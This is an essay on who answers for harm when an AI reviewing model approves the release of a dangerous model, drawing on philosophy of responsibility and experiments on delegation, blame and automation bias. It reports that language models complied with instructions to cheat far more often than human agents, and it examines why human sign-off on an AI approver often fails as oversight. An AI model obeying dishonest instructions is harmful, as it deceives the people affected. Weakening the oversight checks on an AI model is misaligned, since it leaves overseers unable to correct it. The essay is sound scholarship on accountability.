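The officer had no fair chance to find the error in four hours, so she is not to blame for missing it. But she knew she had not examined the data, and she did not need to find an error to refuse. Her responsibility for signing therefore depends on whether she could refuse in practice. Porter distinguishes a power to intervene that a person can use in practice from one that is merely literal, such as a driver's power to take over from a self-driving car with too few seconds left to brake. An officer's veto is also merely literal if the company dismissed the last person who asked for more time. In that case, much of the responsibility for her signature belongs to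 whoever made refusing such a risk to her job.

### What does a commander answer for?

International criminal law holds a commander liable for crimes committed by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them punished. A mistaken approval is not a war crime, so command responsibility is only an analogy here, but it is a useful one because the commander answers for her own failure to act. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* describes a similar argument by Schulzke about autonomous weapons. He blames commanders who deploy such weapons with inadequate rules of engagement or fail to make sure that they are safe to use. Blame on these grounds requires at least negligence.

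The directors have effective control over the reviewing model, since they can restrict it, retrain it or switch it off. Before the fatal release, they had no sign of trouble beyond the known error rate, so they didn't ignore a warning. But if they learn of the error and use the same version for the next release without investigating, they are responsible for a second disaster in a way they weren't for the first. This is true whether or not anyone countersigns the release. The analogy doesn't apply to the officer, because she could stop one release but had no authority over the reviewing model.

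The law of war also leaves accountability gaps when people make the decisions. A soldier who kills civilians through an honest mistake has generally committed no crime, so a commander may have nothing to answer for either. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller concludes that accountability gaps from autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger than those human soldiers leave. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to him, agrees that the human gap exists but says that we should not accept it as inevitable and cannot cleanly compare it with the gap from autonomous weapons. Heller's standard seems fair for blame but less convincing for answerability, because the members of a human panel can at least explain why they approved a decision.

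People who refuse to delegate are still responsible for the results. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, argues that a commander who rejects a more precise AI-enabled option for a slower or less discriminating human process accepts avoidable harm "for the sake of moral safety". Likewise, directors who keep a human panel when they could have a better AI judge are responsible for some of the dangerous models that the panel lets through. This makes delegation easier to justify, but the directors still chose between two risks and can explain why they preferred one.

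### Can someone agree in advance to answer?

*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) proposes "blank check" responsibility, in which a high-ranking person publicly agrees to accept the blame for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if she was not at fault and did not cause the harm. She must be properly informed and free to refuse. If someone forces her to agree, the responsibility probably falls on that person instead. If nobody is willing to agree, the army should not use the weapon. The paper compares her to a ship's captain, who answers for the officers under her because she accepted that responsibility when she took the post. In return for accepting the blame, the high-ranking person gets the prestige of the office, and praise if the weapon performs well.

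The officer who countersigned declared that the evidence about one model was sufficient. She never agreed to answer for every error of the reviewing model, so her countersignature is not a blank cheque of this kind. She also had only four hours to read 200 pages, so she was not well informed, and perhaps she did not sign freely. A chief executive who abolishes the countersignature is a much better candidate for taking on this responsibility. He has the rank, he has time to learn how the reviewing model works, and he can keep the old procedure if he doesn't like the risk. He could announce on the same day that he will answer for every model the system approves.

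In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Maximilian Kiener argues that people can't make themselves blameworthy by announcing that they accept blame. Blame is fitting only where there was fault, so a chief executive who took proper care doesn't become blameworthy by declaring that he is, just as declaring that you deserve hatred doesn't make hatred fitting. If he was careless, he deserves blame whether or not he accepted it. Kiener also sees a problem whether or not accepting blame is optional. If it comes automatically with the office, the holder is exposed to serious accusations over harms he could not foresee when he took the job. If he can decide each time, he may decline, and then nobody has accepted responsibility.

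Kiener thinks a person can take on answerability in this way, though. Like a promise, declaring oneself answerable gives others a new claim, here to an explanation and perhaps also to an apology and precautions against a repeat. The injured can also release the person from these duties, which gives them some say in the aftermath. The person can make the declaration before or after the harm, but only if they were involved in developing or using the system, because victims might feel insulted if a stranger claimed responsibility. Since answering is a much lighter burden than undeserved punishment, a company can fairly make it a condition of the job.

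Advance acceptance also helps with a problem that Kiener raises in his work on the abundance of responsibility. When dozens of people have contributed to a harm, it isn't practical to hold all of them answerable, and it is arbitrary to pick one. If one of them has volunteered, it is fair to start with that person. Advance acceptance is therefore the most promising version of the reply for cases where everyone took care.

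### How far does responsibility stretch?

A president who appoints a judge is responsible for the appointment. If the judge takes bribes and the president ignored the signs, people blame him for choosing her. But people don't expect him to justify her individual rulings, because she can do that herself. Directors who appoint an AI approver are in a more awkward position. If the AI can't answer for its decisions, people will ask the directors to justify them, which only someone who had studied the case could do.

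It gets worse when there are several levels of delegation. A board might approve the general idea of an AI approver and leave the choice of system to the head of safety, who lets a team of engineers set its instructions. The reviewing model may then pass parts of the work to other AI agents. Doubts about the system have to travel back up through the engineers, their manager, the head of safety and the chief executive to the board. If each of these four handovers loses a fifth of them, the board hears about

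0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

of the doubts. The board might then be honestly ignorant of a serious weakness, although it is partly to blame if it never asked for direct reports.

Jiang and Naumov (2025) prove in *Higher-Order Responsibility* that somebody in a chain of delegation is always responsible in some sense. They count a person as responsible for a bad outcome if she could have guaranteed that it wouldn't happen, whatever the others did. If nobody could have, there is a responsibility gap. Anyone who could have guaranteed that there would be no gap is responsible for the gap, which is called second-order responsibility. For example, if a conference paper goes unreviewed, the assigned reviewer is responsible, or, if nobody was assigned, the chair who should have assigned someone.

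The running example fits this scheme if the directors first decide whether to keep the countersignature, and the officer then decides whether to sign. The reviewing model has already approved a dangerous model.

| Directors | Officer | Who is responsible for the harm? | Who is responsible for the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the countersignature | Refuses | There is no harm | There is no gap |
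| Keep the countersignature | Signs | The officer, because refusing would have prevented it | There is no gap |
| Abolish the countersignature | Has no say | Nobody, because keeping the signature would not have guaranteed a refusal | The directors, because keeping it would have left someone responsible |

Responsibility can also be third-order or higher. Jiang and Naumov consider *n* people who decide one after another, each acting once and knowing the earlier choices. They show that at least one of these people is responsible at order *n* or lower, so in this formal sense delegating never makes responsibility disappear.

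The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the definition doesn't depend on whether people knew the model was dangerous. It makes the officer responsible simply because she could have refused, and would do so even if she had had only four minutes. The finding about the directors is more convincing, because they do know they are removing the last person who could have refused.

The harm can also exceed any penalty that the person who promised to answer for it could bear. A chief executive can credibly promise to answer for a model that loses customers' files. If a release kills ten thousand people, he can lose his job, fortune and freedom, but he might lose all of those if it killed ten. Champagne and Tonkens acknowledge that victims may not be satisfied with the punishment, and reply that some fair retribution is better than none. That may be true of retribution, but the promise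 is also supposed to make the executive careful. Suppose ruin would be as bad for him as losing $50 million, and the release does $5 billion of damage. He then stands to lose one cent for every dollar of harm, and his loss would not grow if the damage were greater.

Champagne and Tonkens expect commanders to work hard to make the machines behave well, and they think repeated disasters would discourage people from signing. But the company needs only one volunteer, and the person most willing to sign may be the one who has thought least about the risk. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call the arrangement a form of scapegoating, in which the holder of the highest office takes the blame because nobody else will.

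They also reject a related proposal, the "moral gambit", under which people who use a machine knowing that it might go wrong are responsible if it does. Their counterexample is a traveller who goes on holiday knowing that criminals might rob her. She takes due care and isn't responsible if she is mugged. The example shows that knowing about a risk isn't enough to make someone responsible for the harm. But the traveller mainly endangers herself, and the mugger is to blame. Delegators expose other people to a risk, often for profit, and there is no wrongdoer like the mugger to blame. So they owe those people an explanation that the traveller doesn't owe anyone, even if they took just as much care.

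### When does the officer become a crumple zone?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person closest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, even though she had limited control over the failure, while the technology's reputation stays intact. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Plant managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Yet within two weeks a front-page headline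 attributed the accident mainly to human error.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the car's built-in safety features, including automatic braking. Soon after the crash, before investigators had reported any of this, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

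Elish thinks a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat, because rules can produce one. American aviation rules make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, even though the autopilot does most of the flying. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the plane then crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. A company could do the same to its officer without meaning to. If its rules treat the reviewing model as reliable because the officer signs off on every verdict, every wrong verdict that gets through counts as the officer's failure.

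Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of seeing the malfunction, and the story became public only after months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish expects moral crumple zones mostly soon after highly publicised accidents. A disaster caused by an approved AI model would be such an accident, and reporters would know from the first day who had countersigned the approval.

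An inquiry should therefore separate the charges against the officer:

| Charge | Is it fair? |
|---|---|
| She missed the reviewing model's error | No, because she had no real chance of finding it |
| She accepted the four-hour deadline | Yes, if she could have asked for more time without risking her job |
| She let the public think that she had checked the evidence | Yes, unless she or the company had said openly what her signature meant |
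| She noticed a specific problem and signed anyway | Yes, however little time she had |
| She refuses to explain her part | Yes, because she helped cause the harm and had a duty to guard against it |

All the fair charges concern her own conduct, and none excuses the directors for the deadline or their choice of reviewing model.

### When does the reply succeed?

If the delegators were careless, the reply succeeds easily, because tracing, culpable ignorance and the analogy with command all lead back to them. If they were careful, nobody is to blame, but the reply can still give the injured someone who fairly answers to them. For that, several things have to be true:

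- The delegators knew roughly how often the AI approver is wrong and what it tends to miss, and they had looked for evidence against it.
- They could have refused to delegate, and anyone whose signature the procedure requires could have refused to sign.
- They had considered this kind of harm when they decided to delegate.
- Someone involved in the decision publicly agreed beforehand to answer for the approvals, and has the records to explain them and the authority to withdraw a model.
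- The harm is small enough for a person or a company to make meaningful amends.

If an officer countersigns the approval in the running example, she is the obvious person to question. But she is the wrong one, because she lacked the time to find good reasons to refuse and had no say over the reviewing model. Without a countersignature, the outcome depends on the people who chose to delegate. If they stay silent, the injured have to work out for themselves who chose the system and why. If the chief executive has publicly agreed to answer for it, the version without a signature is arguably fairer, because no officer takes blame that belongs to him.

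Even then, he can explain only why he trusted the reviewing model, which will not satisfy people who think the injured are owed the reasons of a human who approved the decision. The last condition also fails in the catastrophes people fear most, where a chief executive's promise to answer for the outcome would mean very little.

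## How do people behave, and whom do others blame, when a decision goes to a machine?

A chief executive who promises to answer for an AI approver's mistakes has a reason to be careful only if he expects people to hold him to it. If people usually blame the machine or the officer who signed, even when the chief executive deserves it, then delegating is an easy way to escape consequences, and we should expect people who want to escape them to delegate more. Researchers have tested parts of this argument, mostly with students or online volunteers and small sums of money.

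### The wording of the instruction

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more readily when a machine does it for them. In the basic task, a participant watches a die roll in private and reports the result, earning 1 US cent for each point reported. Over ten rolls, an honest person can expect about 35 cents, and someone who always reports a six gets 60.

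In the first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported its own rolls. The other three left the reporting to a machine and differed only in how they could instruct it. A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The share who behaved honestly was nearly the same in both studies:

| What the participant does | Honest | A comparable choice about acceptance decisions |
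|---|---|---|
| Reports the rolls herself | 95% | Officers judge the evidence themselves |
| Writes a rule for each possible roll | about 75% | The company lists the findings that block a release |
| Picks a set of examples to train the machine | about 50% | The company trains the reviewing model on past approvals that it selects |
| Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% | The company tells the reviewing model how to weigh safety against delay |

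When people reported for themselves or wrote explicit rules, the odds of honesty were higher than when they picked examples or set the dial, by a factor of about 13 in the first study and 20 in the second. Part of the drop may come from the answer options. The dial had seven settings, and if only the extreme one counted as honest, people choosing at random would have looked honest one time in seven. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported rolls instead, so the answer options can't explain the whole drop.

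The researchers think a vague instruction spares people the discomfort of telling a machine to lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that she never asked for false reports. But people who wrote rules had to spell out each lie, so this wouldn't explain the fall from 95% to 75%, which surprised the researchers.

The result matters even for a perfectly accurate AI approver, because the approver still applies whatever standard its instructions set. An executive who would never write "ignore failed tests for sabotage" might be comfortable telling the approver to avoid unnecessary delays.

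Vagueness seems to matter more than whether the delegate is a machine, so a company that gives its human experts vague orders could face the same problem. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. Roughly a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines for more of it. In a fourth study, people gave instructions for declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross. They wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%, a small but real difference.

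The human experts are more likely to refuse an improper instruction, though. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though the experiment paid them to comply. The four language models that Köbis and colleagues tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) complied in about 60% of cases in the tax task and 95% in the die task. An explicit prohibition attached to each instruction reduced the models' compliance most, while general reminders about fairness did much less. These models are now well behind the best, so the exact figures are weak evidence about a current reviewing model. They do give a company reason to test, before it replaces its panel, whether the new approver would object to improper instructions as often as the panel did.

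In a supplementary experiment, people chose an agent based on its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A company choosing between two reviewing models is in a similar position, because it can see which has approved more.

### Delegating to a person, or to a die

People shifted unpleasant decisions onto other people long before they could shift them onto machines. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how well this works by putting students in Zurich into groups of four. A "dictator" could give everybody 5 points, or give 9 points each to himself and a second player and 1 point each to two receivers. He could also hand the choice to the second player, who would gain just as much from the unfair split. A point was worth 3 Swiss francs, about $2.40 at the time. In some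 versions of the game, one receiver could then give up a point to take as many as seven points from the others.

A dictator who chose the unfair split himself lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If he delegated and the second player chose it, the dictator lost only 1.31 and the second player lost 3.96. Dictators apparently anticipated this, since 56% of 36 delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17% of 35 when they couldn't. Delegating also earned the most, with an expected 5.93 points against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. In a ten-round version, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, and receivers never began to punish delegators more.

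Groups still ended up with the fair split more often under the threat of punishment, 61% of the time compared with 20% without it. The rate was 63% in a version with punishment but no option to delegate, so delegation changed who was punished for unfairness much more than how often unfairness happened. This is mildly encouraging for acceptance decisions, but the result depends on the delegate. About 60% of the second players chose the fair split when the decision was delegated to them, perhaps because they could lose points themselves.

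Another version replaced the second player with a computerised die, which receivers could not punish. The die chose the unfair split 40% of the time. When it did, dictators lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when they made the unfair choice themselves. Delegating to the die removed about 36% of the punishment, compared with about 69% for delegating to a person. With nobody else to punish, receivers blamed the delegator more, but still less than a dictator who made the unfair choice directly.

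Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a measure of responsibility that predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions. It asks how far a person's act raised the probability of the bad outcome:

responsibility = (probability after the act − probability before it) / (1 − probability before it)

If a person's act lowers the probability of the outcome, the formula gives that person no responsibility and assigns all of it to whoever acts next. Directors who replace a human panel with a more accurate AI approver lower the risk of an error, so by this measure the machine is fully responsible for any error and they are not responsible at all. If people's instincts follow the formula, they may excuse careful delegators and have nobody left to question. Even if they do, directors can still owe an explanation for a risk they reduced.

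### Does a machine shield the person who used it?

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested this with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's payment. For some, the delegate was another participant. For the rest, it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the human participants. The other person could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

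After a good result, people received about the same reward whether they had done the work themselves or delegated it to a human or an algorithm. After a bad result, people who had delegated to a human received on average 10 cents more than those who had done the work themselves, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.56). People who had delegated to the algorithm received 44 cents more than those who had done the work themselves (p = 0.04). Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help decision-makers escape punishment.

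The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. A significant difference in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't show that the groups differ from each other. Working backwards from the reported p-values, the extra leniency for using a machine is 44 − 10 = 34 cents, with a standard error of about 27 cents:

√(16.5² + 21.3²) ≈ 27

A gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in five. The average adjustment was also positive in every case, so "less punishment" here means a larger bonus. Participants didn't exploit the effect, if it exists, since 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a human, a difference that could also be due to chance.

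In the die experiment, by contrast, dictators kept more of the blame when they delegated to a die than when they delegated to a person. The most likely reason is that the delegators in the two studies had different motives. Feier's delegators gained nothing from a bad result, and it was reasonable to hand the puzzles to an equally good algorithm. Bartling and Fischbacher's dictators profited whenever the die landed on the unfair allocation. An AI company profits from approvals, so after a disaster the public will probably see it as more like those dictators than like Feier's delegators.

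### How much blame lands on the machine itself?

In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021), Americans recruited online read about real defendants in Florida and decisions on whether to release them on bail. In one experiment, with 200 people, either an AI program or a human adviser advised the judge. In the other, with 194 people, either an AI program or a human judge made the decision. Each person read eight cases and rated their agreement with statements about the adviser or decision-maker from −3 to 3.

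People gave humans clearly more responsibility than AI programs for the task, including the authority and the duty to do it properly. But they blamed both about equally for what happened, and not very much. For both, the statement they agreed with most was that the agent should justify its decision. Agreement was slightly higher for human advisers than for AI advisers, by 0.167 points, and did not differ significantly between human and AI decision-makers.

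This partly supports the accountability argument, because ordinary people seem to want reasons from whoever decides, even when they see little cause for blame. It doesn't show that they would accept an AI's reasons in place of a human's. Lima and colleagues also didn't ask about the officials who introduced the program, so people may have blamed the AI as well as those officials, or instead of them.

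In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), 513 participants read about an employee, a company or a robot that used a fertiliser which pollutes groundwater. They judged the act about equally wrong whichever agent did it. Their judgements depended much more on whether the agent knew about the pollution, which accounted for roughly 19% of the variation that other factors left unexplained, compared with about 0.1% for the type of agent. An inquiry into a bad approval should therefore expect people to care a great deal about what the reviewing model "knew", and to see a model that has read all the data as having known a lot.

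Eng and Yam, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, found that people are willing to punish machines for wrongdoing but feel that less justice has been done than when they punish a human. If a company deleted its reviewing model after a disaster, the public might still look for a person to blame.

People may blame the wrong person. In experiments by Oexl and Grossman (2013), participants punished dictators less for acting selfishly through an intermediary than for doing so directly, even when the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. They punished that intermediary more than when the dictator made the choice alone. The intermediary did not receive this extra punishment when they could only set off a random draw. The officer with four hours to countersign resembles the intermediary whose choice could not make the outcome fair. If these results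 carry over, people would blame her for signing simply because it looks like a choice.

### The workplace survey

A more recent survey is closer to safety assessments in subject, though not in stakes. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) describes a poll of 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. TRADESAFE, which sells workplace safety equipment, ran the poll in September 2026 and published it on 6 October, according to *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026). The company has a commercial interest in people worrying about workplace safety, but one part of the poll was a proper experiment.

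Workers read about a faulty safety procedure that led to a serious injury. At random, they learned that a person had written it, that an AI system had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or that an AI system had drafted it and nobody had. The share who blamed company leaders or the safety department was:

| Who produced the procedure | Blamed leaders or the safety department |
|---|---|
| AI, with no review | 56% |
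| A person | 49% |
| AI, with a review | 39% |

For the unreviewed AI draft, only 9% blamed the employee who handled the document. Workers evidently didn't accept the AI as an excuse for management. But the 7-point difference between the unreviewed AI draft and the human one may be due to chance, which could produce gaps of up to about 10 points if the three groups were about equal in size. The 17-point difference between the two AI versions is too large for chance alone to explain. Adding a reviewer reduced the blame on leaders and the safety department, even though the procedure was just as wrong and the injury just as serious. Some of that blame presumably moved to the reviewer.

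That gives executives a good reason to want a countersignature, whether or not the signer can check anything. It is also what we would expect from Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone.

The workers disagreed about whether reviews happen. Among company leaders, 74% said that someone independently reviews AI-drafted documents before use, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. The groups may work at different firms, so this doesn't prove that leaders are wrong about their own. Only 18% of all workers said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in such documents. TRADESAFE's vice-president, Herbert Post, said in EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) that leaders may assume someone has checked a document when those closest to the task know that nobody has.

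### Does having to answer make people check?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's advice even though other information available to them contradicts it. An officer who countersigns an AI system's wrong approval might be making either error.

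*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the bias to users, the design of the technology and the organisation around them. The organisation matters most in the running example, because the officer's four-hour deadline would cause errors of omission in anyone, however conscientious. Design can also weaken the motive to check. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warns that military software that reduces people's sense of moral agency may also erode accountability.

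If people check badly because they don't feel responsible, making them accountable should help. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) by giving students a simulated flight task and an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins cites the study as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but says there is surprisingly little research on how accountability works between people and automation.

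Professional pilots reacted differently from the students. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that imposing accountability on pilots in a flight simulator made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but this came from an analysis after the fact, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots already answered to airlines, regulators and passengers for their flying, so having to justify themselves to an experimenter probably added little. A responsible officer at an AI company is more like these pilots than like the students, so telling her again that she is accountable may not change how she reads an assessment.

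What she has to answer for could matter more. Others may judge her by whether the model she approved turned out to be safe (outcome accountability) or by how she reached her decision, including what she read and which doubts she followed up (process accountability). In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the psychological research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more self-critically mainly when they know beforehand that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy, cares more about the process than the result, and has views they don't know. Once people have committed themselves, accountability tends to make them defend what they did.

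Another reason to prefer process accountability for acceptance decisions is that outcomes are almost useless for telling a careful officer from a careless one. If an AI approver is wrong once in 100 approvals, an officer who signs 20 of them without reading anything has about an 82% chance that they all turn out well, and an officer who reads every page would have nearly the same record. A reviewer would have to look at how the two officers worked to tell them apart.

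### A check that nobody performs

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He writes that the evidence suggests people mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong and overruling it in the right cases. He also argues that, because the policies assume people can do this, they make faulty or controversial systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto the staff who use the systems. Green would require an agency to show that using the algorithm is appropriate, and that its form of human oversight works, before adopting either.

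The TRADESAFE results fit his second criticism fairly well. In the same poll, 78% of workers said they trust a safety document more when a qualified person has reviewed it, but about half of those asked said AI drafts get an independent review. A company that announces a review would gain the same trust even if the reviewer only skimmed the document.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that skimming is common. Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026) reports a survey of over 1,000 employed Americans by Resume Now, which sells software for writing CVs. In the survey, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. SafetyNow's *When AI Writes The Safety Policy, Who Owns The Mistake?* describes a warning letter that the US Food and Drug Administration sent in April to a drug manufacturer, Purolea Cosmetics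 Lab. The firm had used AI to write product specifications and production records and had failed to check them, even though it was in a regulated industry and knew that inspectors might come.

Green's argument is strongest against human sign-off that nobody has tested. It doesn't show that human checks never work, since the students in the 2000 experiment checked better when they had to answer for their accuracy. A company could find out whether its own check works by measuring how often its officer catches errors.

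### From small stakes to disasters

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers, and the most a dictator in Zurich could earn from an unfair split was 27 francs. That matters if we want to predict how a chief executive will write instructions for an AI approver. Chief executives have lawyers, reputations and colleagues who read what they write, which might make them more careful than the participants. But they also have far more to gain from a vague instruction, so the experiments could overestimate or underestimate how careful they would be.

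Findings about blame carry over better to a real disaster, because the people assigning blame will mostly be voters, jurors and journalists, who are lay people like the participants. But they would be much angrier than 44 cents can measure, and months of news coverage could change their minds about whom to blame.

The findings about checking are the hardest to apply, because the experiments gave people aids that erred often enough to study. With an AI approver as accurate as the accountability argument assumes, accepting its verdict is usually right, and it becomes hard to tell automation bias from justified trust. Suppose the AI approves 100 models and one of them is dangerous. The officer has enough time and expertise to catch half of such errors, but she also objects wrongly to 10% of the safe models. On average she would object to 0.5 dangerous models and 9.9 safe ones, so an objection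 from her would be right only about

0.5 / (0.5 + 9.9) ≈ 5%

of the time. These figures are invented, but any rare error gives a similar result unless the officer hardly ever raises a false alarm.

The officer would still be right to object if a dangerous release is worse than about 20 needless delays, as it surely is when the release could cause a catastrophe. But her colleagues would remember the delays. An officer who has held up a dozen safe models, each time against the advice of a system with a better record than hers, will find it very hard to hold up another. No laboratory experiment with dice or puzzles has put anyone under that kind of pressure.

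## By what right does anyone accept such a risk on the public's behalf?

An officer's company gives her the authority to hold up a release, even when a better judge advises her not to and she may be wrong about the model. But the people a bad approval would hurt never gave her any authority, and that would be true even if she never made a mistake.

Suppose a retired engineer correctly calculates that a closed bridge can carry traffic, and one night she moves the barriers aside. Every driver crosses safely, but she still had no right to open the bridge. The town council does have that right, even if it relies on a poor survey and the bridge later cracks. Similarly, an AI approver's accuracy bears directly on whether its decisions are correct, but not on whether it is entitled to make them.

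### Aligned enough for whom?

The philosophers Friederich and Dung think people too often talk about alignment as if it were like the strength of a bridge, where a good measurement would settle most of the decision. In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), they list five assumptions behind such talk: that alignment is all or nothing, that it is a natural kind (a category that exists whatever people's purposes are, as gold does), that it is mainly a technical problem, that it is realistically achievable, and that success can be clearly defined. They argue that each may be false, and that the framing may push society to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible.

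The first assumption matters most for an acceptance decision. If models are only more or less aligned, someone has to decide how much is enough. Suppose an AI approver works out, correctly, that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, and that it will otherwise save 300 lives by speeding up medical research. These figures are invented. The expected number of deaths is 100, so anyone who simply counts lives would release the model. But many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. If a death caused counts *w* times as much as a life saved, the release is worthwhile only if

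300 > *w* × 100

which means that *w* must be below 3. Two people who accept every figure can disagree about *w*, and a more accurate approver won't bring them any closer. The sum also leaves out who gets the 300 lives, who bears the risk, and how much the company earns.

The word "aligned" also doesn't specify whose aims the model should serve. A developer may want a chatbot that keeps people talking, its users may want quick answers, and their families may want them to spend less time on it. A model can be well aligned with the developer and badly aligned with everyone else. An approver has to know whose aims take priority when they conflict, and deciding that is a political question.

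In the draft paper *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung argues that values strongly influence alignment research and that the field manages this influence badly. He wants researchers to state their values openly and to let people outside the field, including the public, criticise them. If he is right, value judgements shape the evidence before any approver sees it, for example when researchers choose which kinds of misbehaviour to test for.

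People could set a limit on the risk and leave the AI system to judge whether a model stays within it. This division of labour is sensible and would take the largest value judgement away from the machine, but some would remain. A limit of 1 in 100,000 doesn't specify what counts as a disaster, and a danger nobody had thought of when setting the limit will need a fresh judgement.

### Rule by systems that people cannot follow

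In 2016, six years before he welcomed some responsibility gaps, Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, warned about public decisions that depend on algorithms. He starts from an argument that the philosopher David Estlund describes in order to reject it. Some political decisions have better and worse answers, some people are better at finding them, and so it seems that those people should hold the power. Estlund calls this rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy". An accurate AI approver fits the argument even better than a human expert does. Estlund objects that a procedure has legitimate authority only if people can accept it for reasons they are able to understand, and Danaher turns this objection against machines:

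1. A legitimate way of making decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. So that reliance threatens legitimacy.

Danaher distinguishes this problem from secrecy. A company could end secrecy by publishing everything, but people might still be unable to follow how the system reaches its decisions. His example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is free shelf space. The workers know the purpose of the system, and it wastes less than a human filing scheme, but they can't find anything without it. Danaher fears that a series of useful improvements could gradually make public decisions just as hard to follow. He doesn't think citizens need every technical detail, but he thinks they must be able to examine and question the factors a system relies on, not just know that it gets good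 results.

This case for a human approver is weaker than it first appears. Danaher holds that legitimacy depends on results as well as procedure, so refusing a better system has a moral downside. He also doubts that human review would help, because reviewers can't check a process that nobody can interpret, and if only specialists can interpret it, citizens are ruled by experts instead of algorithms. The responsible officer is one of those experts, and the public has no part in her decision either.

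Danaher's second premise is weaker now than when he wrote, because anyone can ask a chatbot to explain a long safety assessment. But he had considered personal AI assistants as a remedy and doubted that they would make people real participants. He pointed to chess teams that pair humans with computers, where a top-ranked player may be a handicap because she second-guesses the machine too often. Citizens who do best by deferring to an assistant aren't taking much part in the decision. Many would also get their assistant from a company whose model is up for approval.

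Danaher's argument is about public bodies that coerce people, such as courts, legislatures and tax authorities. A company that releases a model doesn't order anyone to do anything. The argument therefore covers an AI approver in a government agency, but it applies to a private company only if exposing people to serious danger needs the same kind of justification as coercing them. That claim is plausible, but Danaher doesn't defend it.

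### Reasons that belong to the case

Another argument is that a public decision's legitimacy depends on the reasons behind it. Courts and agencies get their authority from the legislature, so they may use it only for the ends the legislature chose. Citizens can check this only if each decision rests on reasons that connect the law to the facts of the case, and the people affected can see those reasons. Machine learning sorts cases by their statistical resemblance to earlier ones, in ways that are hard to inspect. A public decision based only on such sorting therefore lacks full democratic legitimacy, however accurate it is. For example, the police may fine a driver because they measured her speed, but not because speeders tend to drive cars like hers.

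The argument draws on the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, who thinks people have an interest both in being treated as equals and in seeing that they are. It works better against risk scores than against an approver built on a language model, because the reviewing model in the running example reads the evidence about one particular model and can give reasons specific to that model, though an inquiry would have to test whether those reasons actually led to the decision.

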